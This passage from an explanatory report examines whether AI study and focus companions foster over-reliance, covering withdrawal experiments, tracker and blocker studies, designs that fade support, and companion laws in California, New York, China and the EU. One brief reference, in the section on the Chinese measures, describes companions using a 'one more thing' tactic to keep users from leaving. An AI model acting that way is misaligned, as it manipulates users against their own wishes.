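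Davison and Valins tested a version of this in 1969 with electric shocks. Participants took a pill between two tests of how much shock they could tolerate. The researchers secretly halved the shocks in the second test, so the pill seemed to have worked. They then told some participants that the pill was a placebo, which led them to believe they had managed by themselves. In a further test, this belief helped them tolerate stronger shocks than participants who still thought a drug had helped them.

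The experiment shows that credit can matter, but it used a pill, which seems to act on the body while the person does nothing. Someone who studies beside an AI can remember doing the studying. The effect may therefore be weaker for a quiet companion than for one that plans each step and decides when the person is ready to stop.

Human support often increases confidence. Fitzsimons and Finkel cite studies in which people whose partners strongly supported their goals felt surer of achieving them and were more likely to do so. One of INA's participants similarly said that its compliments boosted their self-esteem. But someone who feels confident with an aid may not feel confident without it, so a questionnaire would need to ask about both situations.

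### Why relying on something can be sensible

People have always managed themselves partly through others, for example by agreeing to meet a friend at the gym, working in libraries and accepting deadlines. Yet all four routes are based on the assumption that independent effort is the normal state, which an aid might spoil. vanDellen (2008) argues that accounts of self-control are too individualistic, because they credit a person's character for successes that may also depend on other people and the surroundings.

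Changing the surroundings can be a form of self-control. *Situational Strategies for Self-Control* (Duckworth, Gendler and Gross, 2016) points out that self-control isn't always difficult. It can be easier to leave a phone in another room than to resist it on the desk. A person who does this can have good self-control even if they would have checked the phone had it been within reach. Turning on an AI companion before starting work can be the same kind of choice.

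Reliance can also free up effort for other things. A parent who no longer struggles to start the accounts may have more patience at bedtime. Fitzsimons told the Association for Psychological Science that depending on a helpful partner lets people spread their energy across many goals, though outsourcing can look harmful when researchers study one goal in isolation. In their chapter, she and Finkel compare this to couples who share the work of remembering and together remember more than either could alone.

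Fitzsimons and Finkel add that this works only if the partner is reliable and will still be there in future. They also worry that the helper may lose time for their own goals or come to resent the arrangement. That problem doesn't arise with an AI, but a couple can help each other and discuss changes to the arrangement, while a software company can change it without asking the user.

Support can also teach people to do without it. In what teachers call scaffolding, they help a learner with the parts that are too hard and withdraw the help as the learner improves. INA's setup questions, which prompt people to make a vague plan more specific, could work this way. Nine of the 22 participants said the questions helped them act on their intentions. After enough sessions, a student might start asking themselves the same questions. INA would then need to ask less often, or the student might wait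 for its questions instead.

Wicaksono and colleagues tested a prompt that leaves more of the work to the user than an ordinary reminder does. It arrived five or six hours before it was time to act and repeated a plan in the form "if X happens, then do Y". Participants still had to notice X and act on their own. In a four-week study of daily mood reports, these prompts improved compliance and memory of the plan. The sample was too small to measure whether reporting became more automatic, so it is unclear whether people could have managed without the prompts.

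A tool can still affect people after they stop using it. Epstein, Caraway and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond Abandonment to Next Steps*, asked people about life after they gave up self-tracking and examined how the tools' designs continued to influence them. Someone who has tracked their spending for a year may remember roughly what they spend on food. People may therefore abandon an app because it failed or because they have learned enough from it.

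Support for someone with ADHD may never need to be phased out. Disability accommodations change a person's circumstances so that an impairment matters less. Glasses do the same, and people who wear them aren't expected to practise seeing without them. If a body double lets someone with persistent difficulties in planning and starting tasks keep a job, removing that support to make them more self-reliant could lead to them losing the job.

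Unlike glasses, an AI companion can send pictures of the user's screen to a company, and an update can change how it behaves overnight. A person with ADHD can also have skills that practice would improve, even if the underlying difficulty remains. The need to accommodate that difficulty is a good reason not to treat lasting use as a failure, but it doesn't make every product safe to depend on.

### Telling reliance from over-reliance

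Over-reliance is reliance that leaves a person worse off, so neither frequent use nor wanting to continue is enough to establish it. Fourteen of INA's 22 participants were positive about using it again if it became available, but that could mean they found it useful. Four other signs are better evidence of over-reliance.

One risk is that the user comes to rely on a product they don't control. A companion can go offline the night before a deadline, double in price or change personality after an update. Lift changed its name to Coach.me while Renfree and colleagues were studying it. A new name is harmless, but losing a year's records or a favourite feature might not be. How much this matters depends on the alternatives. Someone who can go to a library or call a friend is inconvenienced for an evening, while someone who has arranged their whole working day around one app could lose their income.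 People can face this risk even if their own abilities are intact, and having a backup may be a better answer than using the companion less.

An AI companion that works perfectly can still do harm by replacing human support. A student who stops going to a study group because the AI is easier may also lose friends and people who would notice if they were struggling. The harm depends on what the person would have done without the AI. The students who studied with Blossom at two in the morning probably weren't turning down other company. Similarly, a developer who is too anxious to ask a colleague for help may lose nothing by working beside an AI, unless it removes their last reason to try asking.

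Distress without the aid is harder to judge, because most people would be annoyed to lose something useful, and a short-sighted driver would be right to panic without glasses. Distress suggests over-reliance when it is out of proportion to the practical loss. For example, someone may be able to do a task alone but feel too anxious to start when the companion is unavailable, or may keep using a companion that makes them miserable because they are afraid to stop.

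Loss of ability is the most direct sign of weakened self-regulation, but it is easy to mistake an old difficulty for a new one. David, the retired vice president whose coach came up with the term "body double", struggled in his home office after he retired. His administrative assistant may have compensated for a difficulty he had always had, or he may have lost skills he no longer needed. To tell which, an observer would have to know how well he managed before he had an assistant.

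## What happens to attention and persistence when the AI is taken away?

Nobody recorded how David worked before he had an assistant, so we can't tell from his struggles in retirement whether having one weakened him. A withdrawal test measures how well people work alone before they use an aid and after they lose it, and compares them with people who never had it. In three short experiments with a similar design, people who had just used an AI chatbot solved fewer problems without it than people who had worked alone throughout. In two of the three, they also gave up more often. But the chatbot supplied answers, which a task companion doesn't, so aids that only prompt, track or block are a closer comparison. People seem to lose much of the benefit when these aids are removed, but there is little evidence that they end up worse off than before they started. None of the studies of task companions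 described so far included a withdrawal test.

### How a withdrawal test works

The test takes the change among people who used the aid and subtracts the change among people who never had it:

effect = (users after − users before) − (others after − others before)

Everyone works without the aid for both measurements. As an invented example, suppose a university gives a randomly chosen half of a group of students a study companion for a term. Beforehand, both halves are on task 60% of the time when they study alone. After the university takes the companion away, the students who had it are on task 55% of the time and the others 62%. The effect is (55 − 60) − (62 − 60), or −7 percentage points.

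The test includes students without a companion because people change over a term anyway. For example, they get used to the work or concentrate more as exams approach. If the students without a companion had instead fallen to 52%, the users would have been 3 points ahead, even though they were studying less attentively than before.

People's performance with a companion doesn't show how well they will focus without it. For example, users who are on task 75% of the time with the companion might manage either 55% or 65% alone. If they drop to 55%, and the companion had been adding 15 points, then losing its help accounts for 15 of the 20 points lost. Only the remaining 5 could reflect a weaker ability to study alone.

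The result also depends on when it is measured, because people may be annoyed or disorganised on their first day without a companion and have recovered a month later. Recording can also change how people behave, as most of the students with the Blossom robot reported, so both groups need the same cameras or logging software.

### When an AI that gives answers disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people did 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Just over half had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar disappeared for the last three problems. The control group had no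 help at any point. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

The table shows how people did on the final problems, when nobody had the AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (fractions) | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second (fractions) | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
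| Third (reading) | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment probably exaggerated the gap. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to make sure everyone could do basic fractions, but people in the AI group could pass without this skill by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with the AI. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions and had good reason to skip the last three problems.

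The second experiment fixed this by testing all 667 participants on three easy fractions at the start and using the results to decide whom to exclude. Exclusion rates were similar, at 12% with the AI and 13% without. The control group also had a sidebar this time, which showed solutions they had already seen and disappeared at the same stage as the AI. The gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 12. The skipping result is compatible with no difference, but also with the AI group skipping about 6 points more.

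The second experiment measured people before and after, so it fits the formula for a withdrawal test. Calculated from the published figures, the effect is about −5 points, because the AI group's solve rate fell by about 4 points between the first test and the last while the control group's rose by 1. The final problems were harder than the first, which is another reason to compare the AI group with a control group and not just with its own earlier score.

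In the third experiment, 201 people worked on reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test. The AI group had GPT-5 for five questions and then did three without it. They skipped significantly more often than the control group, but the averages imply only about 20 skipped questions in the AI group and two or three in the control group. The researchers also counted answers given in under five seconds as skips, since nobody could have read the texts that quickly. Both differences remained significant when they left out the two lowest scorers from the AI group.

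The evidence that people solved fewer problems is stronger than the evidence that they became less persistent. In the second experiment, the AI group solved about 79% of the final problems they attempted, compared with 83% for the control group, so extra skipping does not fully explain their lower score. Missed practice may be part of the reason. One of the three final problems repeated one from earlier in the session. People in the control group had either solved it themselves or seen the solution after getting it wrong, while someone with the AI could have copied the answer without reading how to get it.

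Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why persistence might fall. An AI that finishes a problem in seconds could change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working unaided feels like more effort. People who never struggle through a problem also don't find out what they are capable of. The experiments did not test either explanation.

Neither explanation applies well to a task companion. A student working beside Blossom still spends as long on each problem as it takes and finds out whether they can solve it. Liu and colleagues studied an AI that supplied solutions, so their result is only weak evidence about a companion that leaves the work to the user. Working alone could feel duller after working with a companion, but that is a guess.

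The experiments also lasted only about 15 minutes each and tested people immediately after they lost access to the AI. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects would last for hours or days, or whether they would build up with daily use. Participants also faced no penalty for skipping, whereas a student who skips part of an assignment loses marks.

### Does it matter what kind of help people had?

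At the end of the second experiment, 189 of the 308 participants in the AI group said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 82 who said they had asked for hints or explanations solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group.

People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the comparison can't show that asking for answers caused the losses. This makes the result less reassuring about companions, which give less help than a hint, than it seems. The remaining 37 people, who said they hadn't used the AI at all, solved 89% of the final problems, while the control group, which had also worked without AI, solved only 77%. The non-users must therefore have differed from the control group in some other way, perhaps in ability or determination, and the same could be true of those who asked only for hints. The groups did not differ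 significantly on the first test, but its three easy problems may not be enough to reveal such differences.

Studies in which researchers control the kind of help avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani's group in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse later without it. A version that guided students through the problems partly prevented the harm.

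Bastani and her co-authors also studied who should decide when students get help. Knowledge at Wharton's *When does AI assistance undermine learning* describes their three-month study in chess clubs. Students who could ask an AI tutor for help whenever they wanted improved by 30%, compared with 64% for students who received only automatic help. INSEAD Knowledge's *How on-demand AI assistance undermines learning* adds that the on-demand group completed 24% fewer training games. The losses came from asking for help with problems that were difficult but within the student's reach. Help with very easy or very hard problems made little difference.

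Both groups of chess students had some AI help, so the comparison can't show how either would have done without it. It suggests that people find it hard to ration help that is always available, even when they want to improve. A companion such as INA steps in according to its own rules, so users don't choose when to get help. But they still choose whether to turn it on, and someone who starts it for every small task will get little practice at working alone.

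### Losing prompts after four weeks

*Impact of AI assistance on student agency* (Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that is more like a task companion, because it prompted students to improve their work without doing it for them. The 1,625 students on ten courses reviewed learning materials made by other students, and the AI asked them to improve reviews that were too general or lacked detail.

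All the students had these prompts for four weeks. For the next four, the researchers randomly assigned them to keep the prompts, lose them, get a self-monitoring checklist instead, or have both.

Students who lost the prompts wrote worse reviews than those who kept them, according to PsyPost's *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it*. The system flagged their reviews more often, and the reviews were shorter, less relevant to the material and more like each student's previous ones. But these students did not spend significantly less time on them, so they don't seem to have stopped trying. They may just not have noticed what was missing. For a companion that monitors attention, the equivalent would be a user who still wants to work but is slower to notice that their attention has drifted.

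The checklist was meant to help students monitor themselves. Darvishi and colleagues conclude that such strategies can help make up for the AI's absence, though less effectively than the AI itself, while PsyPost describes the checklist group's reviews as similarly poor. Students given both the checklist and the prompts did not do significantly better than those given the prompts alone.

Darvishi and colleagues also conclude that students tended to rely on the AI instead of learning from it. The experiment partly supports this, since four weeks of prompts did not teach students to write equally good reviews alone. But it can't show that the prompts made them worse, because every student began with the prompts. Those who lost them may have gone back to reviewing as they would have if they had never had them.

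### Trackers, blockers and reminders

Activity trackers share some functions with task companions, such as recording what people do and giving them feedback. In *I track, therefore I walk*, Attig and Franke (2018) surveyed 210 users about times when their tracker was unavailable. They found that being less motivated to be active without the tracker was part of everyday use. The drop was larger among people who exercised for external reasons and smaller among those who valued activity for its own sake. This fits the idea that people depend less on an aid when they have another reason to do the task.

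The survey asked people about their motivation but did not take anyone's tracker away. Someone who forgets to charge their tracker may put off a run because it won't count, then go the next day. That brief dip in motivation is different from motivation that stays low after the person gives up the tracker for good.

In longer trials, the tracker is often also the instrument that measures activity, so researchers can't remove it without losing their data. Instead, they withdraw the support around it. *Fitbit Use and Activity Levels From Intervention to 2 Years After* followed people for two years after a 12-week randomised trial. One group had received a full exercise programme, with more feedback and more accountability to other people, and the other a light version.

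The full programme led to more exercise while it lasted. Activity then fell in both groups, and their averages over the two years were similar. The full group's activity was steadier, with a trend towards keeping some of the gains, whereas it should have ended up below the light group's if the extra accountability had made people dependent. Both groups wore the tracker less over time, so the researchers have less data on the days when people may have been least active.

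People's activity doesn't always fall when a programme becomes less intensive. In *Fitbit wear-time and patterns of activity in cancer survivors*, participants kept up their step counts throughout a 24-week trial, including the maintenance phase. But they were still wearing their trackers most of the time, so the trial didn't test what happens when the tracker is taken away.

Comparing people before and after they choose to stop using a tracker can mislead, because a decline blamed on losing the tracker may have begun earlier. *Patterns in Weight and Physical Activity Tracking Data* found that in the weeks before people stopped recording their weight, they were already walking about 220 fewer steps a day than when they had tracked continuously. They had also begun to gain weight, after losing it during continuous tracking.

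The same uncertainty affects the interviews about Lift, the habit app, because people often stopped using it when something else was disrupting their routines. Renfree and colleagues found that the behaviours people managed best with the app tended to be small and specific, such as five push-ups, and often followed something they already did, such as brushing their teeth. That existing routine is still there as a cue after the app is gone, so these behaviours might be more likely to last, but the interviews don't establish whether they did.

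Even if reminders hinder habits, as Stawarz and colleagues found, people who lapse after the reminders stop are not necessarily worse off than before they had them. Someone who starts taking a daily walk because of phone reminders, then quits three months later when the reminders stop, is back where they began.

The best evidence on blockers comes from *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 467 people to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks but still allowed calls and texts. They randomly assigned one group to have the block for the first two weeks of the study and the other for the second two.

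In the first group, daily screen time fell from 314 minutes to 161 during the block, then rose to 265 in the two weeks after it ended, reversing about two-thirds of the reduction. The group also took a test of sustained attention, in which they had to press a key when they saw a city but not a mountain. Their average accuracy score rose from 2.75 to 2.91 during the block and was 2.85 two weeks later, which was not a significant decline.

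A blocker removes the need to resist temptation. Once the internet came back, people did not use their phones more than they had before, at least over two weeks, which suggests that self-control does not weaken quickly without practice. Castelo and colleagues suggest that blocking the internet may even give people practice at focusing on one thing at a time.

The study did not fully test withdrawal because no group went without the block throughout, and the other group had it during the final two weeks. Some of the remaining reduction in screen time might have happened anyway, since the second group's screen time fell by 14 minutes in the first two weeks, before their block began. Only 119 of the 467 people kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days, so many had experienced little blocking before it ended. Most participants were also motivated to use their phones less, which may have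 helped them keep some of the benefit.

### Studies of dependence over months

A companion could affect people gradually over months, which short experiments would miss. Most of the longer studies did not randomly assign people to use AI. *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* followed students through a semester-long course. Among students who used large language models, those who used them for more than half of their assignments consistently scored lower on exams than those who used them less. Students who put more of their own input into their prompts tended to score higher.

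Exam scores are a better measure of ability than marks for coursework done with AI. But struggling students may turn to AI more, so the lower scores don't show that AI harmed them. The gap between students who prompted more and less actively also narrowed over the semester. The study suggests that many students learn to use AI without hurting their exam results, perhaps because they find out from early exams what they can't yet do alone. If so, occasionally working without a companion might help people notice whether they are becoming dependent on it.

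Liu and colleagues also cite an observational study by Budzyń's group, which raised the possibility that using AI during colonoscopies had weakened doctors' skills. This is a closer parallel to AI companions than an AI that solves fractions, because the doctor still carries out the examination. But the study had no random assignment, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed.

Surveys are even weaker evidence, because they usually ask the same people to judge both how they use AI and how it affects them. Student Voice AI's *Students reflect more critically when they stay in charge of AI* (2026) describes a survey of 145 students in the UK and 164 in China. Those who said they took more initiative and made more of the decisions when using AI also reported more reflection. Students who think of themselves as conscientious might rate themselves highly on both, regardless of how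 AI affects them.

There are also longer randomised experiments, but they did not measure attention or effort after the AI was taken away. Liu and colleagues cite one by Barcaui, in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework later did worse on a measure of knowledge. The four-week ChatGPT trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI measured emotional dependence on the chatbot, but not whether people could still work without it.

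### What INA's users noticed away from the computer

The interviews with INA's users are the most encouraging evidence that a task companion could have lasting benefits. But almost as many people noticed benefits in their offline lives with the simple reminder as with INA, so any real benefit may come mostly from stating an intention.

When interviewers asked about changes in habits or strategies, Choi and colleagues recorded positive comments from only three people about INA, and from two about each of the other programs. Two people also commented negatively on INA's effect on their offline lives. A week is a short time to change a habit, so the low numbers are not surprising.

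A bigger limitation is that the interviews took place the day after each week ended, so people were mostly describing evenings and breaks in a week when they still had INA.

Choi and colleagues collected data that could hint at what happens when INA is taken away. Participants used the three programs in random order, so some used the simple reminder after INA and others before it. If a week with INA had made people less able to manage without it, those who had already used it should have been off-task more during their reminder week than those who hadn't. This would be a crude comparison, because there were only 22 participants and the reminder is itself an aid. The researchers' statistical model did not include the order of the programs, so the published averages don't show whether this happened.

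They also gave applicants a questionnaire on self-regulation before the trial, but left the answers out of the analysis because they later judged them unrelated to their research questions.

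## How can designers and lawmakers limit over-reliance?

Designers can reduce a companion's support as users improve, leaving them to notice distractions and start tasks on their own more often. Trials have tested parts of this approach, but they lasted only weeks and did not measure whether people became more self-reliant. Companion laws in California, New York and China mainly address emotional attachment and suicide risk, and they exempt many products for work and study. EU law affects some focus companions more directly because it bans AI that infers emotions from people's faces, voices or movements at work and in education. Official guidance extends the ban to AI that infers students' attention.

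### Leaving more of the work to the user

INA's nudges may leave users with little practice at noticing that they have drifted off task. A companion could instead ask "What are you doing right now?" and give its own view only after the user answers. Deshmukh's voice assistant, which has not been tested, would ask reflective questions. The closest experimental evidence comes from Darvishi and colleagues, who gave a checklist to students who no longer had AI prompts. The checklist made up for part of the loss at best.

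A question that appears only after a lapse also reveals its answer. Asking at irregular times, including while the user is working, would avoid this but interrupt the user more often.

Users may feel less controlled if they set their own goals and alert thresholds. Most people in the INA trial found it helpful to enter an intention, but they could not change how sensitive the program was. The best setting differs between people. The invented companion from earlier made 85 correct alerts and 90 wrong ones in 1,000 checks. If the user raises the threshold so that it makes only 60 correct alerts and 18 wrong ones, the share of wrong alerts falls from just over half to under a quarter, but the user loses 25 useful alerts. A fairly focused student might prefer the higher threshold, while someone who regularly loses whole mornings to YouTube might not.

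Users can also set the threshold so high that the companion never objects. One compromise would be to let them change the threshold only between sessions, since they have the most reason to silence the companion during one.

When a detection is uncertain, the response should cause the user little inconvenience if the detection is wrong. ViBe's rewinds did not meet this standard, and Meenakshi V and colleagues have not tested the dismissible pause they propose instead. Fomi responds mildly, showing a yellow dot when a site may or may not be a distraction. INA's pop-ups are also mild, but some users found them disruptive, so even gentle alerts need to be accurate.

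A companion can also direct people towards human company. Linthicum's report argues that AI companions should help people practise human connection, not replace it, a view based on workshop discussions rather than a trial. A study companion could offer once a week to book a session with another user, or help an anxious developer write a message inviting a colleague to work alongside them. It would have to stop suggesting this if the person refused, because repeated suggestions could hurt someone who has nobody to invite.

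Processing data on the user's own device protects privacy and reduces dependence on the company. Deshmukh's design processes data locally, so it should keep running without an internet connection. The privacy complaints about INA suggest that users want local processing, but they don't show that local processing makes people more self-reliant. A model small enough to run on a laptop may also misjudge what is on the screen more often and raise more false alarms.

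### How support could fade

The students in Darvishi's study lost their prompts all at once, and INA gave the same support all week, so neither study shows whether withdrawing help gradually works.

The schedule below is an invented example. A student plans to revise for an hour after breakfast, five days a week. A session succeeds if the student starts within ten minutes of finishing breakfast and completes the planned exercise. The student keeps the record, so sessions can still be tracked when the companion is off. After a week with four or five successes, the companion gives less support the next week. After a week with three, support stays the same. After a week with two or fewer, support returns to its previous level.

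| Week | Support | Successes out of 5 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message after breakfast, check-in every 20 minutes, pop-up after each lapse | 4 | Less support |
| 2 | Check-ins and pop-ups, but no message | 4 | Less support |
| 3 | One question halfway through about what the student is doing | 2 | Back to week 2's support |
| 4 | Same as week 2 | 4 | Less support |
| 5 | Same as week 3 | 5 | Less support |
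| 6 | Companion off unless the student turns it on | 3 | No change |
| 7 | Same as week 6 | 4 | Student decides whether to keep it |

The companion drops the morning message first so that breakfast can become the cue for starting. In week 3 the student has a cold and two other deadlines, and misses three sessions. The companion goes back only one step, and the student loses no streak or points. If the student had struggled again in week 5, they would probably need week 2's support for now. Someone with ADHD might keep that support permanently.

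Five sessions provide little evidence of whether a student needs less support. If the sessions are independent, a student with a 60% chance of success in each would still succeed in four or five of them about a third of the time. The companion would often reduce its support too early, so it needs a way to restore that support. Averaging over two weeks would make such mistakes rarer but slow the whole process.

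Subscription companies have little reason to build the last two weeks of this schedule, but a university or health service that pays for the companion could make fading a condition of the contract.

### Which companions do the laws cover?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to LexBlog. It covers AI systems that converse in a human-like way and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It doesn't seem to cover Blossom, which doesn't use language, or Fomi, which mostly shows a dot. It might cover Focus Buddy, which holds conversations and starts check-ins.

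The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as "productivity and analysis related to source information". This phrase could cover productivity in general or just work with documents. Because of the word "only", a study companion might not qualify if its users also talk to it about a bad day.

Operators of the chatbots the law covers must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. They must also say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not require a warning about dependence.

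Governor Gavin Newsom signed another law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. California laws signed in September normally take effect the following January, so SB 243's original duties should still apply in December 2026.

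New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions or preferences, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to meet the definition, so one that only remembers yesterday's essay doesn't qualify. If it also asks how the user feels about the essay and goes on to discuss their family, it could.

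Even then, the law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements. An app sold as a way to get more done could therefore be exempt while a very similar one sold as a companion might not be, even though users can grow equally attached to either.

China's interim measures came into force on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily). They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction (City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, 2026). Work assistants and study services are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. A program like INA would probably be exempt, but a study partner that comforts a student every evening might not be.

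The measures forbid providers of emotional interaction services from offering virtual relatives to minors. The Chinese homework website, which a news headline called an "AI virtual parent", is a good test case for this rule. The site is probably an exempt study service if it just tells a child to put down the phone, but if it behaved like a loving parent, it could be illegal to offer it to the children it was made for. The legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) argue that the measures' core concepts need refining, and recommend combining a general definition with a list of examples.

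The Chinese measures come closest to addressing over-reliance, for the services they cover. Providers must not aim to replace social contact or encourage dependence. They must let users leave easily and must not prolong the conversation to keep them from leaving, which seems to rule out the "one more thing" tactic that De Freitas and colleagues tested.

Providers must also let users copy their chat records and, where possible, give notice before closing the service. These duties would help people who have built their working day around the product. The fines are modest, however. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they reach about $15,000 for serious violations, or about $30,000 for violations that harm someone's life or health. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which a large company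 would have more reason to fear.

### Do timed reminders suit hours of work?

All three laws require operators to interrupt long use with a message, but they differ in who gets it and what it says.

| Law | Who gets the message | When | What it says |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours | Take a break, and the chatbot is not human |
| New York | All users | At the start, up to once a day, and at least every three hours | You are not communicating with a human |
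| China | All users | Every two hours of continuous use | Pay attention to how long you have used the service |

The full text of the Chinese rules applies the reminder to all continuous use, and Just Security interprets it that way too. Latham & Watkins' summary instead ties the reminder to signs of dependence.

In a statement published in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, New York's governor presented the message that an AI companion isn't human as a way to "interrupt extended use". But *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) doesn't require operators to suggest a break. Someone using a focus app usually knows that it isn't human, so the message is unlikely to change how much they rely on it.

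These intervals make more sense for a chatbot that people talk to continuously. A student might work beside a quiet companion for six hours but talk with it for only six minutes. The laws don't specify whether the silent time counts. If it does, the student gets reminders that may arrive in the middle of a difficult paragraph, like the water-bottle cat's prompts. But people need breaks from desk work, and a companion could give the reminder slightly early, when the student finishes a task.

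Chinese providers must also remind users that an AI generates the content when they detect signs of excessive dependence. That could help someone who has begun to treat a chatbot as a partner, but it does little for a student who knows the companion is software and still can't start studying without it.

The provider could give a more useful warning by telling the student that they have used the companion for their last 30 sessions and suggesting they try the next one alone. It would need to count sessions but not analyse the student's emotions. Users who need lasting support should be able to turn the warning off, because frequent use alone doesn't show over-reliance.

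### Europe's limits on inferring attention

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which includes facial expressions, posture, voice and the way someone types.

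The Commission's examples of banned uses include an educational institution using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives a similar example in *Prohibited practices*, but notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. The act's own examples of emotions include happiness, anger and shame but not attention, so a company could argue that detecting attention is legal.

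INA and Fomi analyse what is on the screen, so the ban probably doesn't affect them, though it could if they began to infer frustration from typing rhythm. Webcam companions are harder to classify. The guidelines allow a university to track where students look during an online exam, provided the software doesn't infer emotions. A European university using ViBe could similarly argue that the software only checks whether the right face is visible. That argument would be weaker if the software labelled students as bored based on their expressions.

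The guidelines allow a language-learning app to use emotion recognition outside an educational institution, unless an institution requires students to use the app. A student could therefore choose to study at home with a webcam companion that reads emotions, even though their university could not require it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the act still classes emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk.

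The ban's effect on people who monitor themselves at work is less certain. The guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly and mention self-employment, and the Dutch data protection authority includes working from home. A freelancer who installs a companion that detects boredom might therefore be using a banned system. But the ban exists because employers and schools have power over the people they monitor, and nobody has that power over this freelancer.

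The guidelines do allow call centres to use emotion recognition for personal training if managers responsible for staffing don't see the results and the system has no effect on the employee's job. The same reasoning would favour a companion that reports only to its user, though the guidelines don't discuss that case.

### What developers' policies cover

AI companies also publish rules for their own models. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on real-world ties to its rules, the Model Spec. The section discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Its examples concern emotional closeness, loneliness and relationship advice, so it offers little guidance on how to respond to someone who can't start work without ChatGPT.

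Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a broader test under which reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, unless they have said they want to improve their own abilities. Its examples are coding and emotional support, but the principle would also apply to a student who wants to learn to study alone.

These policies guide what a model says, but a company that builds a focus app on the model still decides how often the app sends nudges, whether it gradually reduces its support, and what happens when a user tries to cancel.

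### Could restrictions take away useful support?

Restrictions may also harm people who have few alternatives. Linthicum's report lists accessible support for such people as a possible benefit of AI companions, and the workshop's participants disagreed about when protecting adults becomes paternalism. TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* takes its title from a therapist's view of China's rules. Those rules partly address this concern by encouraging providers to develop companionship for older people and support for particular groups.

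The strength of the objection depends on the restriction. A reminder interrupts a disabled adult for a few seconds, but a time limit could do more harm. A 16-year-old with ADHD, for example, might do three hours of homework beside a companion because both parents work late. If a law ended the session after two hours, the teenager might not finish. Counting only the time spent in conversation would still limit long chats but leave the quiet company available. Lawmakers could also let a parent extend the limit for schoolwork.

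Special protection for vulnerable people raises a similar problem. Dong and Wang criticise China's measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and propose also considering people's mental condition. That could help someone in a crisis, but if it led companies to restrict everyone with a diagnosis, people with ADHD could lose a tool that is useful to them because of their condition.

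The EU's medical exception is too narrow to solve this. Under the guidelines, therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices, and monitoring general well-being doesn't qualify. A school wanting to give a student with ADHD a webcam companion that infers attention would probably need one certified as a medical device. It could more easily offer a companion that monitors only the screen, or one like Blossom that observes nothing.
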